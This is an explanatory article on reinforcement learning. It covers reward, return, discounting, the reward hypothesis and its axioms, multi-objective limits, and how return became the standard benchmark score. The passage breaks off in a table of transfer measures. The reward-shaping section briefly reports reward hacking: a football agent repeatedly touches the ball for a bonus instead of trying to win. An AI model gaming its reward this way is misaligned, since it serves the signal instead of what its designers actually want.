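# Reward as a stand-in for human preference, and as the standard score for pretrained agents

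## What are reward, return and preference, and what is a pretrained agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot's surroundings or a conversation with a user, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. After training, researchers usually evaluate the agent by letting it run and reporting the total reward. Many of them treat that total as a measure of both how well the agent did the task and how much people would like what it did. The second interpretation does not follow from the first, and explaining why requires distinguishing several things that people tend to call "reward".

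### From reward to return

In each turn of the loop, the environment gives the agent an observation, such as the current screen of a game or the joint angles of a robot arm, and the agent chooses an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward. A rule called the reward function determines the reward, usually from only the situation, the action and the situation that follows. The rule can be simple. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, a walking robot gets reward in proportion to its forward motion, an agent in a maze gets −1 for every step before it escapes, and an office robot gets +1 for each empty can it collects. The chapter treats the computation of reward as outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must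 not be able to change it at will.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In most current systems, it is a neural network that takes in observations and outputs a probability for each possible action. A trajectory is the record of what the agent observed and did while following its policy. Many tasks divide into separate runs, called episodes, such as single plays of a game.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. In the simplest case every reward counts in full. Many training methods instead shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

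G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) explains that the discount keeps the sum finite when a run never ends and gives more weight to rewards that arrive sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 the formula is the plain sum again. The discount can also be read as an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at the next step. Murphy leaves the choice of both γ and the reward function to the designer, so the return depends on two human decisions made before the agent acts.

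Most environments involve chance, so the same policy can earn a different return on each run. Researchers therefore usually score a policy by its expected return, which they estimate by averaging the returns from many runs.

### Goal, preference and reward function

The intended goal is what the designer wants done, whether or not anybody has managed to write it down as a reward function. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the goal from the reward with a thought experiment. Alice has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent that maximises reward. She has to settle what the task is, and she then has to find a signal that will get Bob to do it. Reward, they suggest, is better understood as an answer to her second problem than to her first. It is a language into which Alice translates her task, and a translation can be poor even when she knows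 exactly what she means. (The claim that a good translation always exists goes by the name of the reward hypothesis.)

Abel and colleagues let Alice's task, before she translates it, be an ordering that ranks policies or trajectories from better to worse. She may leave some pairs unranked. They use an ordering because naming only the best behaviour leaves out how the other behaviours compare. In their example, a small grid has a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best route, but it does not distinguish between an agent that stands still forever and one that walks straight into the fire, a difference Alice presumably cares about.

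An ordering of this kind is a set of preferences. A preference here is a person's judgement that one behaviour or outcome is better than another, with no measure of how much better. The person need not be the designer. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) write that the people with a stake in a self-driving car include passengers, manufacturers, regulators, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, and local residents, and that the weight each group deserves may vary by region. They had found no research on how to measure whether a scoring rule fits those people's interests.

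A reward function assigns a number to every step, including steps nobody thought about. Researchers can write one by hand or learn one from people's judgements, and a learned one is called a reward model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can observe the reward function a person is assumed to have. A learning method therefore has to assume a model of how people choose. If that model describes them badly, the learned reward function may also be a bad approximation of theirs.

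### The pits and the stars

This invented example uses elements much like those of a grid game in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* by Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025). The designer gives +10 for reaching the finish, +5 for each star, −10 for falling into a pit and −1 for each step. A cautious policy keeps well away from the pits, takes 6 steps and collects no stars. A bold policy takes 10 steps and collects two stars, but its route is slippery, and one run in five ends in a pit instead of at the finish.

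| Run | Chance | Finish or pit | Stars | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100% | +10 | 0 | −6 | 4 |
| Bold, reaches the finish | 80% | +10 | +10 | −10 | 10 |
| Bold, falls into the pit | 20% | −10 | +10 | −10 | −10 |

The bold policy's expected return is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 and the cautious policy's is 4, so the bold policy is better by that measure.

If falling into the pit loses P points instead of 10, the bold policy's expected return becomes 8 − 0.2P, which is below 4 when P exceeds 20. A penalty above 1.5 per step, or stars worth less than 4, would also reverse the ranking. The routes and the risk of falling stay the same. Only the weights change, and they express the designer's preference about how bad a fall is compared with a missed star, which no data from inside the game could supply.

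Which policy is preferred depends on the player. Liu and colleagues imagine three kinds of player: a beginner who mostly wants to avoid the pits, a speed-runner who wants to finish fast, and an achievement hunter who wants the stars. The hunter would probably take the bold policy here. The beginner and the speed-runner would both take the cautious one, but for unrelated reasons. They would disagree about a four-step route along the edge of a pit, so we can learn rather little about what a person values from one comparison between two behaviours.

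The example also shows the difference between judging a policy and judging a trajectory. Someone who watches a single bold run sees an outcome worth 10 or −10, never the average of 6. A viewer who sees the fall may well prefer the cautious run, and can still agree without contradiction that bold play is better on the whole.

### Reward's two jobs

The reward function has two uses in practice. During training, the learning algorithm uses it to work out how to change the policy. After training, researchers use it to evaluate the policy. According to Knox and colleagues, a performance metric gives each policy a number by which policies can be ranked, and in reinforcement learning that number is normally the expected return.

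In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues start from a designer who has an objective reward function for evaluating behaviour and can build a different one into the agent to guide it. A common reason to use a different function is that the objective reward arrives too rarely to learn from. An agent that gets a point only for winning a football match may play for a very long time before it gets any feedback, so the designer adds hints, a practice known as reward shaping. These hints can mislead the agent. In Murphy's example, a football agent given a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

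A hint is safe if the designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s) and adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from s to s′. Stepping up to the ball then earns a bonus and stepping away cancels it (exactly, when γ = 1), so the agent can't accumulate bonuses by going back and forth. Murphy cites a proof that the total changes only by a constant. Many designers do not take this precaution, or at least do not report it. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 had mixed shaping into the reward, for instance by penalising lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. They advise defining the true reward and the hints separately and reporting the return under each.

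Even a single reward function can favour different policies in training and in scoring, because the two may add up the rewards differently. *Habitats* (2026) trains its policies with a discount and then scores them without one. This is ordinary practice. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the typical final score as an average of returns over the last several episodes, and argues that discounting creates a gap between what the agent optimises and what the researcher measures. If the two stars in the invented game are at steps 7 and 9 of the bold route and training uses γ = 0.9, the discounted return is about 1.2 for the cautious policy and 0.6 for the bold one, so training favours caution. The undiscounted score still has bold ahead by 6 to 4. A researcher who saw only that score might conclude that the agent had failed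 to learn, although it had maximised the discounted return it was trained on.

*Habitats* also evaluates every policy in a population under every reward function in that population, which gives a grid of returns instead of a single column. The grid is a useful reminder that a return always depends on the reward function used to compute it. In papers, the "ground truth" reward generally means the benchmark reward, the function that comes with the test environment. This function defines the score in that environment, but it may or may not reflect what people want.

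Researchers sometimes test the reward function itself, for example by training a policy on it and measuring how well the policy performs. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids this because training is resource-intensive and a trained policy shows only which behaviour the function ranks highest. Instead, it compares how the learned function and the benchmark reward rank a large set of trajectories, including bad ones. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), which concerns robot policies, separately measures whether predicted reward identifies the best candidate in a pool and whether the updated policy completes its tasks. A reward function could do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other.

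### Pretrained agents and how to adapt them

A pretrained agent is one that has been trained before someone puts it to a new use. It may have learned by ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward, practising live in a game or simulator. Liu and colleagues note that games suit this especially well because a game engine can run many fast copies in parallel. The agent may instead have learned from recorded data without acting, either by imitating demonstrations or by working out from a log of past behaviour which actions led to reward. Researchers call live practice "online" learning and learning from a fixed record "offline" learning.

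Some agents pretrain without any task. They receive what Murphy calls intrinsic reward, such as a bonus for trying an action they have rarely tried in a given situation. Researchers hope that what these agents learn about their surroundings will be useful for later tasks. Language models start by learning to predict text. This training uses no reward function for a task, but the resulting model can still serve as a policy by reading a description of the situation and writing out an action.

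One agent can have several of these histories. The "initial policy" in *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots that learn from visual reward models, was first trained on demonstrations of opening a middle drawer. It then had more supervised training, online reinforcement learning against one reward model, and 600 steps of offline training weighted by another. The offline training raised the number of wrong-object failures from 1 to 7 out of 32. An agent can therefore start a study with faults caused by earlier objectives, which is a good reason to measure every later change against that starting point, as *CriticHack* does.

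A designer can adapt a pretrained agent by training it further. Offline-to-online methods start with a large, often mediocre record of behaviour, then let the agent practise live to earn a higher return. Liu and colleagues do the reverse, which they call online-to-offline. They start with an agent that already earns a high return and use a small set of recordings of human play to try to make it behave more like those players. Their reward model learns from pairs of short trajectories, one from a human and one from the agent, to score the human's higher. The method treats the human's trajectory as preferred because a human produced it, without anyone comparing the two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for language models, people do compare answers. A reward model learns to score the favoured answer higher, and further training raises the language model's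 score.

The alternative is to steer the agent while it runs, without changing the trained network. Some policies take a goal as input along with the observation, so the designer can supply a different goal. A written instruction steers a language model in a similar way. The designer can also sample several actions or answers from the agent and keep the one that a reward model scores highest.

However the designer adapts the agent, people can then score it with more than one reward function. If the designer adapts the bold agent from the invented game for a beginner who dreads the pits, its return under the original weights falls from 6 to 4, even though the beginner gets what she asked for.

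## Why is cumulative reward thought able to express what people want?

Much of reinforcement learning assumes that a designer like Alice can always translate her task into reward. Richard Sutton stated this assumption, the reward hypothesis, in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. If this is true, some reward function ranks agents exactly as the designer would, and scoring agents by a single number, their return, need not lose anything.

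Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If the goal is a fixed rule that names the right action in every situation, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that the hypothesis holds trivially, because the designer can give +1 whenever the agent takes the prescribed action and −1 otherwise. But this requires the designer to know the right behaviour already, and such a reward isn't much use for evaluation. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that finding the best policy in a complex environment is often impossible, so a reward function also has to rank the imperfect policies that training produces.

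### Making the hypothesis precise

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, therefore treat a goal as a set of preferences and ask which preferences a reward function can reproduce. They call a sequence of observations and actions a history. Because of chance, a policy produces a probability distribution over histories, and they define a goal as a preference relation over these distributions. This definition doesn't refer to any particular environment, which only determines which histories can occur.

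The next step is to get from histories to policies. A person prefers policy 1 to policy 2 if, for all histories beyond some length, she prefers the distribution over histories that policy 1 produces. A reward function ranks policy 1 higher if its expected return is higher at every length beyond some point. The discount γ can also vary from step to step. For example, setting it to 0 at the end of a run separates one episode from the next.

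Under these definitions, the hypothesis becomes the mathematical claim that, for every preference relation, some reward function and discount rank all policies in the same order as that relation. This claim is false in general, but Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward function and discount exist exactly when the preference relation satisfies five axioms.

### The five axioms

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under uncertainty. Bowling and colleagues illustrate them with a person choosing between an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

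Completeness requires her to be able to compare any two options. She may prefer the apple, prefer the banana or be equally happy with either. Transitivity requires that if she prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate, she also prefers the apple to the chocolate.

Independence concerns gambles. Suppose she prefers the apple to the banana, and we offer her a choice between two coins with the same chance of heads. Both give chocolate on tails. On heads, the first gives the apple and the second gives the banana. Independence requires her to choose the first coin, whatever that chance is. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by asking us to imagine that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, her choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, she would rather have the apple.

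Continuity requires that if she ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate last, she finds some gamble between the apple and the chocolate exactly as good as a guaranteed banana. Someone with a severe chocolate allergy might refuse every such gamble, however small the risk, which would violate the axiom. For everyone else, the odds in that gamble determine the banana's value. If the apple is worth 1 and the chocolate 0, and she is indifferent between the banana and a gamble with a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, then the banana is worth 0.7.

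Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if we can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that she prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The outcomes are whole histories, so the theorem assigns a utility to each history but not to the individual steps within it.

We can easily turn this into a kind of reward by setting the reward for each step to the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. The rewards then add up to the right total, but the same step can earn different rewards depending on everything that came before it. For example, a diner who likes variety and is planning two dinners values curry on the second night highly after a salad but very little after another curry. Researchers call a reward function Markov if it depends only on the latest step, and nearly all of reinforcement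 learning uses Markov rewards. A Markov reward function can't value the second dinner correctly unless the step includes a record of the first.

The fifth axiom excludes preferences like the diner's. Bowling and colleagues call it temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two possible futures, let t be a single step that could come before either, and let t·A mean "t, then A". The axiom requires the person to be indifferent between these two gambles:

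- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B with probability γ/(1 + γ)
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A with probability γ/(1 + γ)

When γ = 1, every probability is one half. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you spend the afternoon at the beach or at the dentist, and you have to put a ten-minute queue before one of them. The axiom requires you not to care which, because either choice gives you the same chance of queueing and the same chance of ending up at the beach. Someone who minds the queue more before the dentist than before the beach violates the axiom, because how much they mind the queue depends on what comes after it.

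Her preference for t·A over t·B must be γ times as strong as her preference for A over B. When γ is below 1, an earlier step can therefore weaken her preference between possible futures, but can't reverse it. The diner breaks this requirement because her first curry reverses her preference. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier proposed a closely related axiom, memorylessness, under which a person can ignore the past when she compares possible futures.

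### From preferences to rewards

The theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward function r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and the person always prefers the distribution with the higher expected u. Here u(t·h) is the utility of taking step t and then living through history h. If we apply the formula repeatedly to a history of three steps, we get r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃, which is the return with a discount that can change from step to step.

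Bowling and colleagues give the proof in an appendix, and its main part is short. They assign the empty history a utility of 0 and define r(t) as the utility of the single step t. With h as one future and the empty history as the other, the fifth axiom requires the person to be indifferent between the two gambles, so the gambles have equal expected utilities. Multiplying both sides of that equality by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the formula.

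The theorem also implies that a designer can multiply every reward by the same positive number without changing any preference. Multiplying the rewards in the invented game of pits and stars by 10 gives the bold policy 60 and the cautious one 40, so the bold policy still ranks higher. Adding a constant to every step's reward, however, can change preferences. If we subtract 1 per step, the bold policy's ten steps take it from 6 to −4, the cautious policy's six steps take it from 4 to −2, and the ranking flips. Because rewards can be rescaled, a return of 60 has no meaning on its own. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language, in that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it stands for.

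In the theorem, the preferences also determine the discount, though Murphy treats it as the designer's choice. An undiscounted total, the usual score for a finished agent, requires the fifth axiom to hold with γ = 1 at every step. Bowling and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a stronger condition that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. Roughly, it implies that someone can choose the best version of each part of a run without looking at the other parts.

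### When the designer holds the preferences

So far, the preferences have belonged to the agent that receives the reward. In practice, they usually belong to a designer, Alice, while a separate agent, Bob, receives the reward. Bowling and colleagues adapt the theorem by giving Alice her own stream of observations, which may include things Bob never sees. The five axioms now apply to her preferences over her own histories. She computes a reward from what she has just observed, applies the discount herself and sends Bob the result, so Bob only has to add up the numbers.

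Suppose a cleaning robot is scratching the floor. Its owner can see the scratches, but the robot has no sensor that detects them. She can lower its reward for every scratch. If her preferences obey the axioms, the theorem guarantees that suitable rewards exist, but not that the robot can work out why it is losing reward.

A person's preferences may not obey the axioms. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented many ways human choices depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals differ from her behaviour in pursuing them, and that the theorem concerns only goals she could express rationally. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but it is less helpful to a researcher who has only people's choices to learn from.

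### Goals about situations that never arise

Before this theorem, Abel, Dabney and colleagues had found tasks that no Markov reward function can express. One has two situations and two actions, and Alice accepts only one policy. For example, a robot can stay in the kitchen or go down to the cellar. Alice wants it to stay in the kitchen forever, but to turn left if it is ever in the cellar. Another policy also keeps the robot in the kitchen forever, but would have it turn right in the cellar. The robot never enters the cellar under either policy, so both collect the same rewards and no reward function can rank one above the other.

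Bowling and colleagues answer that this preference breaks one of their definitions. They derive preferences between policies from preferences between histories. These two policies produce identical histories, so if we care only about what happens, we have no reason to prefer one over the other.

People may care about more than what happens. Skalse and Abate study what they call modal tasks, in which an agent's score depends partly on what it could have done. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started, which it could obey for a whole run without ever going back. They prove that Markov rewards typically cannot express such tasks. A similar problem arises in testing, because an agent's cumulative reward does not directly measure how it would act in situations the test never produces.

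### Goals that depend on the past

In the second counterexample from Abel and colleagues, the agent passes through both situations, and Alice wants it to take a different action in each, but she doesn't mind which action it takes in which situation. A cook who must serve chicken at one meal and fish at the other, in either order, has the same task.

No reward function that scores each meal separately can express this. For chicken then fish to beat chicken then chicken, fish must earn more than chicken at dinner. For fish then chicken to beat fish then fish, chicken must earn more than fish at dinner. These can't both be true, and discounting doesn't help because it shrinks both dinners' rewards without changing which is larger. Abel and colleagues give another example, in which a robot on a grid should always keep moving in the same direction. If the robot's situation includes only its position,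 no Markov reward can rank the four acceptable policies above all the others.

These preferences violate the fifth axiom because lunch reverses the ranking of dinners. We can fix this by adding memory to the state, the description of the current situation on which the reward depends. If the state at dinner includes what the cook served for lunch, a reward of +1 for serving the other dish is enough to express the preference. The moving robot needs to remember only its last direction. In Bowling and colleagues' version, a separate designer can keep this memory herself and use it to compute the reward, but an agent without the same memory may be unable to act on it.

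Adding memory works well when the goal depends on one or two facts about the past. When the goal depends on more, it can require far more states, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. Adding memory also weakens the hypothesis. If the state includes the entire past, the first four axioms are enough to guarantee that a reward function exists, and the fifth rules out no further preferences. A reward function then exists for far more preferences, but it may be too large to write down or learn.

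Inexpressible tasks also occur outside specially built examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in very small environments, mostly with four situations and three actions, and used an algorithm to check whether any reward function could separate them from the other policies. In nearly every configuration, some of the 200 sets tested were inexpressible, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are a poor sample of what people want, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a real designer would run into the problem.

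### Several objectives and constraints

A designer often wants several things at once. Bowling and colleagues imagine a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. The designer could reward each of these separately and then look for one reward function that combines them. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can reproduce her ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards, such as three times safety plus timeliness.

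Many sensible rules for combining objectives aren't weighted sums. Someone may put safety first and use timeliness only to break ties, judge each policy by its worst score on any objective, or want the most punctual taxi among those that meet a safety threshold. No single Markov reward reproduces any of these rankings, except in special cases where the objectives hardly conflict. Skalse and Abate explain why with an agent that can earn a point on either of two objectives and wants to raise the lower one. Its best choice depends on the points it has already collected, which a Markov reward can't take into account.

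The theorem can matter less in practice. If a researcher compares a fixed list of ten taxis, a large enough weight on safety will always reproduce the safety-first ranking. The proof concerns rankings of every possible policy, including pairs whose safety differs by an arbitrarily small amount.

Constraints pose a more interesting problem because they conflict with independence, and memory does not resolve that conflict. Bowling and colleagues use an environment in which the agent chooses left (L) or right (R) twice. Each history earns a main reward and a second reward, which we can think of as timeliness and safety.

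| History | Main reward (timeliness) | Second reward (safety) |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The designer wants the highest expected timeliness, as long as expected safety is at least 0. Plan A is an even chance of RL or RR, which gives an expected 0.5 for timeliness and 0 for safety. Plan B is LL, which gives 1 for timeliness and −1 for safety. Plan B violates the safety constraint, so she prefers Plan A.

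Each plan can be mixed equally with RR, so that a fair coin decides whether the taxi follows the plan or does RR. The mixture with A has an expected timeliness of 0.25 and an expected safety of 0.5. The mixture with B has 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures now satisfy the constraint, and the one with B is more punctual, so she prefers it. This reversal violates independence, so no reward function can express her objective.

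Bowling and colleagues reply that the objective is at fault. Suppose she chooses the mixture with B and the coin tells the taxi to follow the plan. The taxi then drives the unsafe route LL, and the only justification is that the coin could have landed the other way and produced a safe trip. If she could choose again at that moment, she would choose A. They compare this to a person who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, after 100 days, takes the $100 immediately. Their principle, sequential consistency, is that the best way to continue from any point shouldn't depend on pasts that didn't happen. It follows from independence, and they think it is much harder to reject.

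I think most readers would find this persuasive for a single taxi with a passenger inside. It is less persuasive for an operator who must keep a fleet's average emissions below a legal limit, because that rule is meant to let clean trips make up for dirty ones. The operator could still use reward by treating the whole fleet's day as one history, keeping the running total of emissions in the state, and subtracting reward if the total goes over the limit. That replaces a limit on the expected total with a penalty on the actual one, which is a slightly different goal but perhaps closer to what the regulator meant.

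### Aversion to risk

A person may prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, although the second has a higher expected return (5.5). Skalse and Abate use this example to introduce risk aversion, much of which is compatible with the first four axioms. Utility only has to rise more slowly as the total grows, so that going from 0 to 5 is worth more than going from 5 to 11.

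That utility is hard to divide into rewards for each step, because the value of the next point depends on how many points the agent already has. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't apply this kind of curve to the total. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If its designer dislikes variation strongly enough, the agent should always choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. The agent must remember the first number to do this, and once the state includes that number, a reward function can make this behaviour optimal. Abel and Ho cite later work that adds a running total to the state to express goals such as keeping the return within a range.

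Memory does not help with every kind of caution. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people's answers violate independence. In the usual version, the first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. The second choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people choose the chance of $5 million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, so no utility function fits both answers.

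*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) takes this as a reason to consider other ways of describing goals. A defender of the axioms can answer that people who choose like this are making a mistake. A third option is to narrow the independence axiom. Some training methods give an agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, and *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) reconciles these bonuses with the theory by applying independence only to chance in the environment. But the chance in Allais's gambles is in the environment, so the narrower axiom still conflicts with the choices people make there.

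### Values that cannot be compared

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also question completeness, which looks like the most harmless axiom. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on whether values such as happiness and justice have any common measure. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. The same may be true of comparing a walk on the beach with a good breakfast, since a person can value both without having a common measure for them.

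Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If you are indifferent between two jobs, a small pay rise in one should make you prefer that job, but if you can't compare them, the rise may change nothing. Completeness allows indifference but rules out being unable to compare.

Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that economists have developed versions of the theory without this axiom. A designer could also keep several rewards without combining them. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a reward made up of several numbers can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies, which a single number often can't. But if one agent scores higher on the first number and another scores higher on the second, the rewards alone don't determine which agent is better overall.

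A single reward function ranks every pair of agents or scores them as tied, including pairs the designer never managed to compare. The returns don't show which rankings reflect her view and which exist only because the function had to produce a number. It may also be a mistake to describe every goal as a preference between outcomes. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that Bowling and colleagues settled the reward hypothesis on its own terms, but argues that open-ended evolution involves a kind of goal-directed behaviour that the hypothesis was never designed to describe.

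### What the theorem leaves open

If Alice's preferences obey the axioms, a suitable reward function exists, but this is no evidence that the function in front of her is the right one. The theorem also holds in reverse, so every Markov reward function, with its discount, corresponds to some set of preferences that obeys all five axioms. A function with a misplaced minus sign is therefore just as coherent as the one its designer meant to write, but it expresses different preferences, quite possibly ones that nobody holds.

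Abel and colleagues give a small demonstration in the grid with a goal square and a fire square. The agent slips sideways 35% of the time, and Alice accepts only two policies, both extremely careful near the fire. Their algorithm found a reward function that expresses this task, and an agent trained on it learned one of the two policies. Agents trained on the usual reward for this grid, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, came close to Alice's policies but did not match them, because slightly less cautious policies earn more of that reward.

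Bowling and colleagues give a procedure for constructing the right reward function from a person's preferences. The person ranks single steps and pairs of steps, and the procedure then finds the break-even gamble that places each on a common scale. The work grows only a little faster than the number of distinct steps. But even a simple video game has an enormous number of distinct screens, and the procedure assumes that the person's answers are precise and consistent with the axioms.

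A reward function that works in one environment may also fail in another. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments even when no single function expresses it in all of them. Bowling and colleagues avoid this by defining preferences over histories without mentioning the environment, so that one function works in every environment. This helps only a designer who can state her preferences in that form. If she wants the agent to behave in a particular way in a particular environment, she may need a new reward function when she moves a pretrained agent to another one.

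The theorem also doesn't determine whose preferences the reward should express. Skalse and Abate point out that their result about weighted sums resembles one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about groups of people. Suppose that each member's preferences and the group's can be represented by von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Harsanyi showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, but his theorem doesn't supply the weights. For a self-driving car, somebody has to decide how much a passenger's time counts against a pedestrian's safety. Two researchers who choose different weights can test the same cars, calculate every return correctly and still disagree about which car is best.

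## How did return become the standard score for pretrained agents?

A benchmark fixes the reward function before anyone trains on it, so researchers can agree on which agent scored highest even if they weight goals such as a taxi's safety and punctuality differently. Reinforcement learning researchers first used such benchmarks for agents that learned one task from scratch. They later applied the same scores to pretrained agents and mostly kept the reward functions unchanged.

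### Game scores

Video games were a convenient place to start because they already keep score. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console. The agent sees the screen and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward is usually the change in the game's score since the last frame, so its undiscounted return is the final score. Bellemare and colleagues wanted games designed by other people, to keep the experimenter's bias out of the test. They tuned their agents on five games and tested them on 50 others. Each agent practised a game for 5,000 episodes, then played 500 more with learning switched off. They repeated this 30 times and reported the average score from the episodes without learning.

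Scores from different games are hard to combine. In the reference table of *Atari-5* (2022), which condenses the benchmark to five games, an average human scores 12.1 at Boxing and 47,388.7 at Asteroids. Researchers therefore usually rescale each game so that random play gets 0 and the human gets 100:

Human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

At Breakout, random play scores 1.72 and the human 30.5. An agent that scores 20 gets 100 × 18.28 / 28.78 = 63.5.

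The formula also gives a point different weight in different games. One more point raises the normalised score by 3.5 at Breakout, by 8.3 at Boxing and by 46.5 at Double Dunk, a basketball game in which the human scores only 2.15 points more than random play. An average over all the games therefore counts one point at Double Dunk for more than five at Boxing. The average is a weighted sum, like the taxi designer's, but nobody chose its weights to express a preference.

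Normalised scores also depend on the choice of human reference. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never played Atari games, and warned that they were not trying to set an accurate human benchmark. The beginner scored −2 at Boxing, slightly worse than random play at −1. Using those two scores would make the denominator negative and give better agents lower normalised scores. Later work settled on stronger players, and that choice has lasted. *ANO* (2026), which introduces a new training algorithm, still takes most of its human scores from a 2015 paper.

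### Simulated robots and recorded data

Simulated robots have no built-in score, so researchers wrote reward functions for them, often ones that reward forward speed. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of such tasks, every return falls between 0 and 1,000 by design. The running tasks built on the MuJoCo physics simulator have no obvious limits, so *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) had to use the lowest and highest returns from its own experiments. Human performance can't serve as a reference either, because people can't run as a two-legged simulated cheetah. Researchers usually compare the agent with another trained agent instead.

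Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, applied this to offline learning. Their benchmark supplies fixed records of behaviour for training and a simulator for testing. Its score is

Normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (expert − random)

One of its tasks uses HalfCheetah, the simulated cheetah, and a million steps recorded from a partly trained agent. An offline method called BEAR, which keeps the new policy close to the recorded behaviour, earned an average return of 4,897.0. The reference returns, as *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists them, are −280.18 for random actions and 12,135.0 for the expert. The normalised score is therefore

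100 × (4,897.0 + 280.18) / (12,135.0 + 280.18) = 41.7

The expert here is an agent trained with an ordinary online algorithm, so reading this score as "42% as good as an expert" would be misleading. On other D4RL tasks, a score of 100 stands for a hand-designed controller, an estimate of the highest possible score, or a policy that imitated people and then improved through reinforcement learning. Agents can score above 100: on a task about merging traffic, one method scored 196.4, nearly twice as far above random as the hand-designed controller. For a robot ant in a maze, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the score is close to a plain success rate.

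### Measuring what pretraining adds

A normalised score describes an agent at one moment. To find out whether pretraining helped, a researcher must also compare the agent with one that wasn't pretrained. Work on transfer, in which an agent uses what it learned on one task in another, had already produced ways to make that comparison. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) lists five measures.

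An invented example shows how they work. Two agents each play six blocks of 100 episodes of a new task and update their policies only between blocks. One is pretrained and the other starts from scratch. Their average returns per episode are:

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 30 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 70 |
| From scratch | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 75 | 80 |

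| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpstart | Return before any practice on the new task | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Final performance | Return at the end of practice | 70 − 80 = −10 |
| Total reward | All the reward collected during practice | 34,500 − 28,500 = 6,000 |
| Transfer ratio | The gain in total reward, as a share of the total from scratch | 6,000 / 28,500 = 0.21 |
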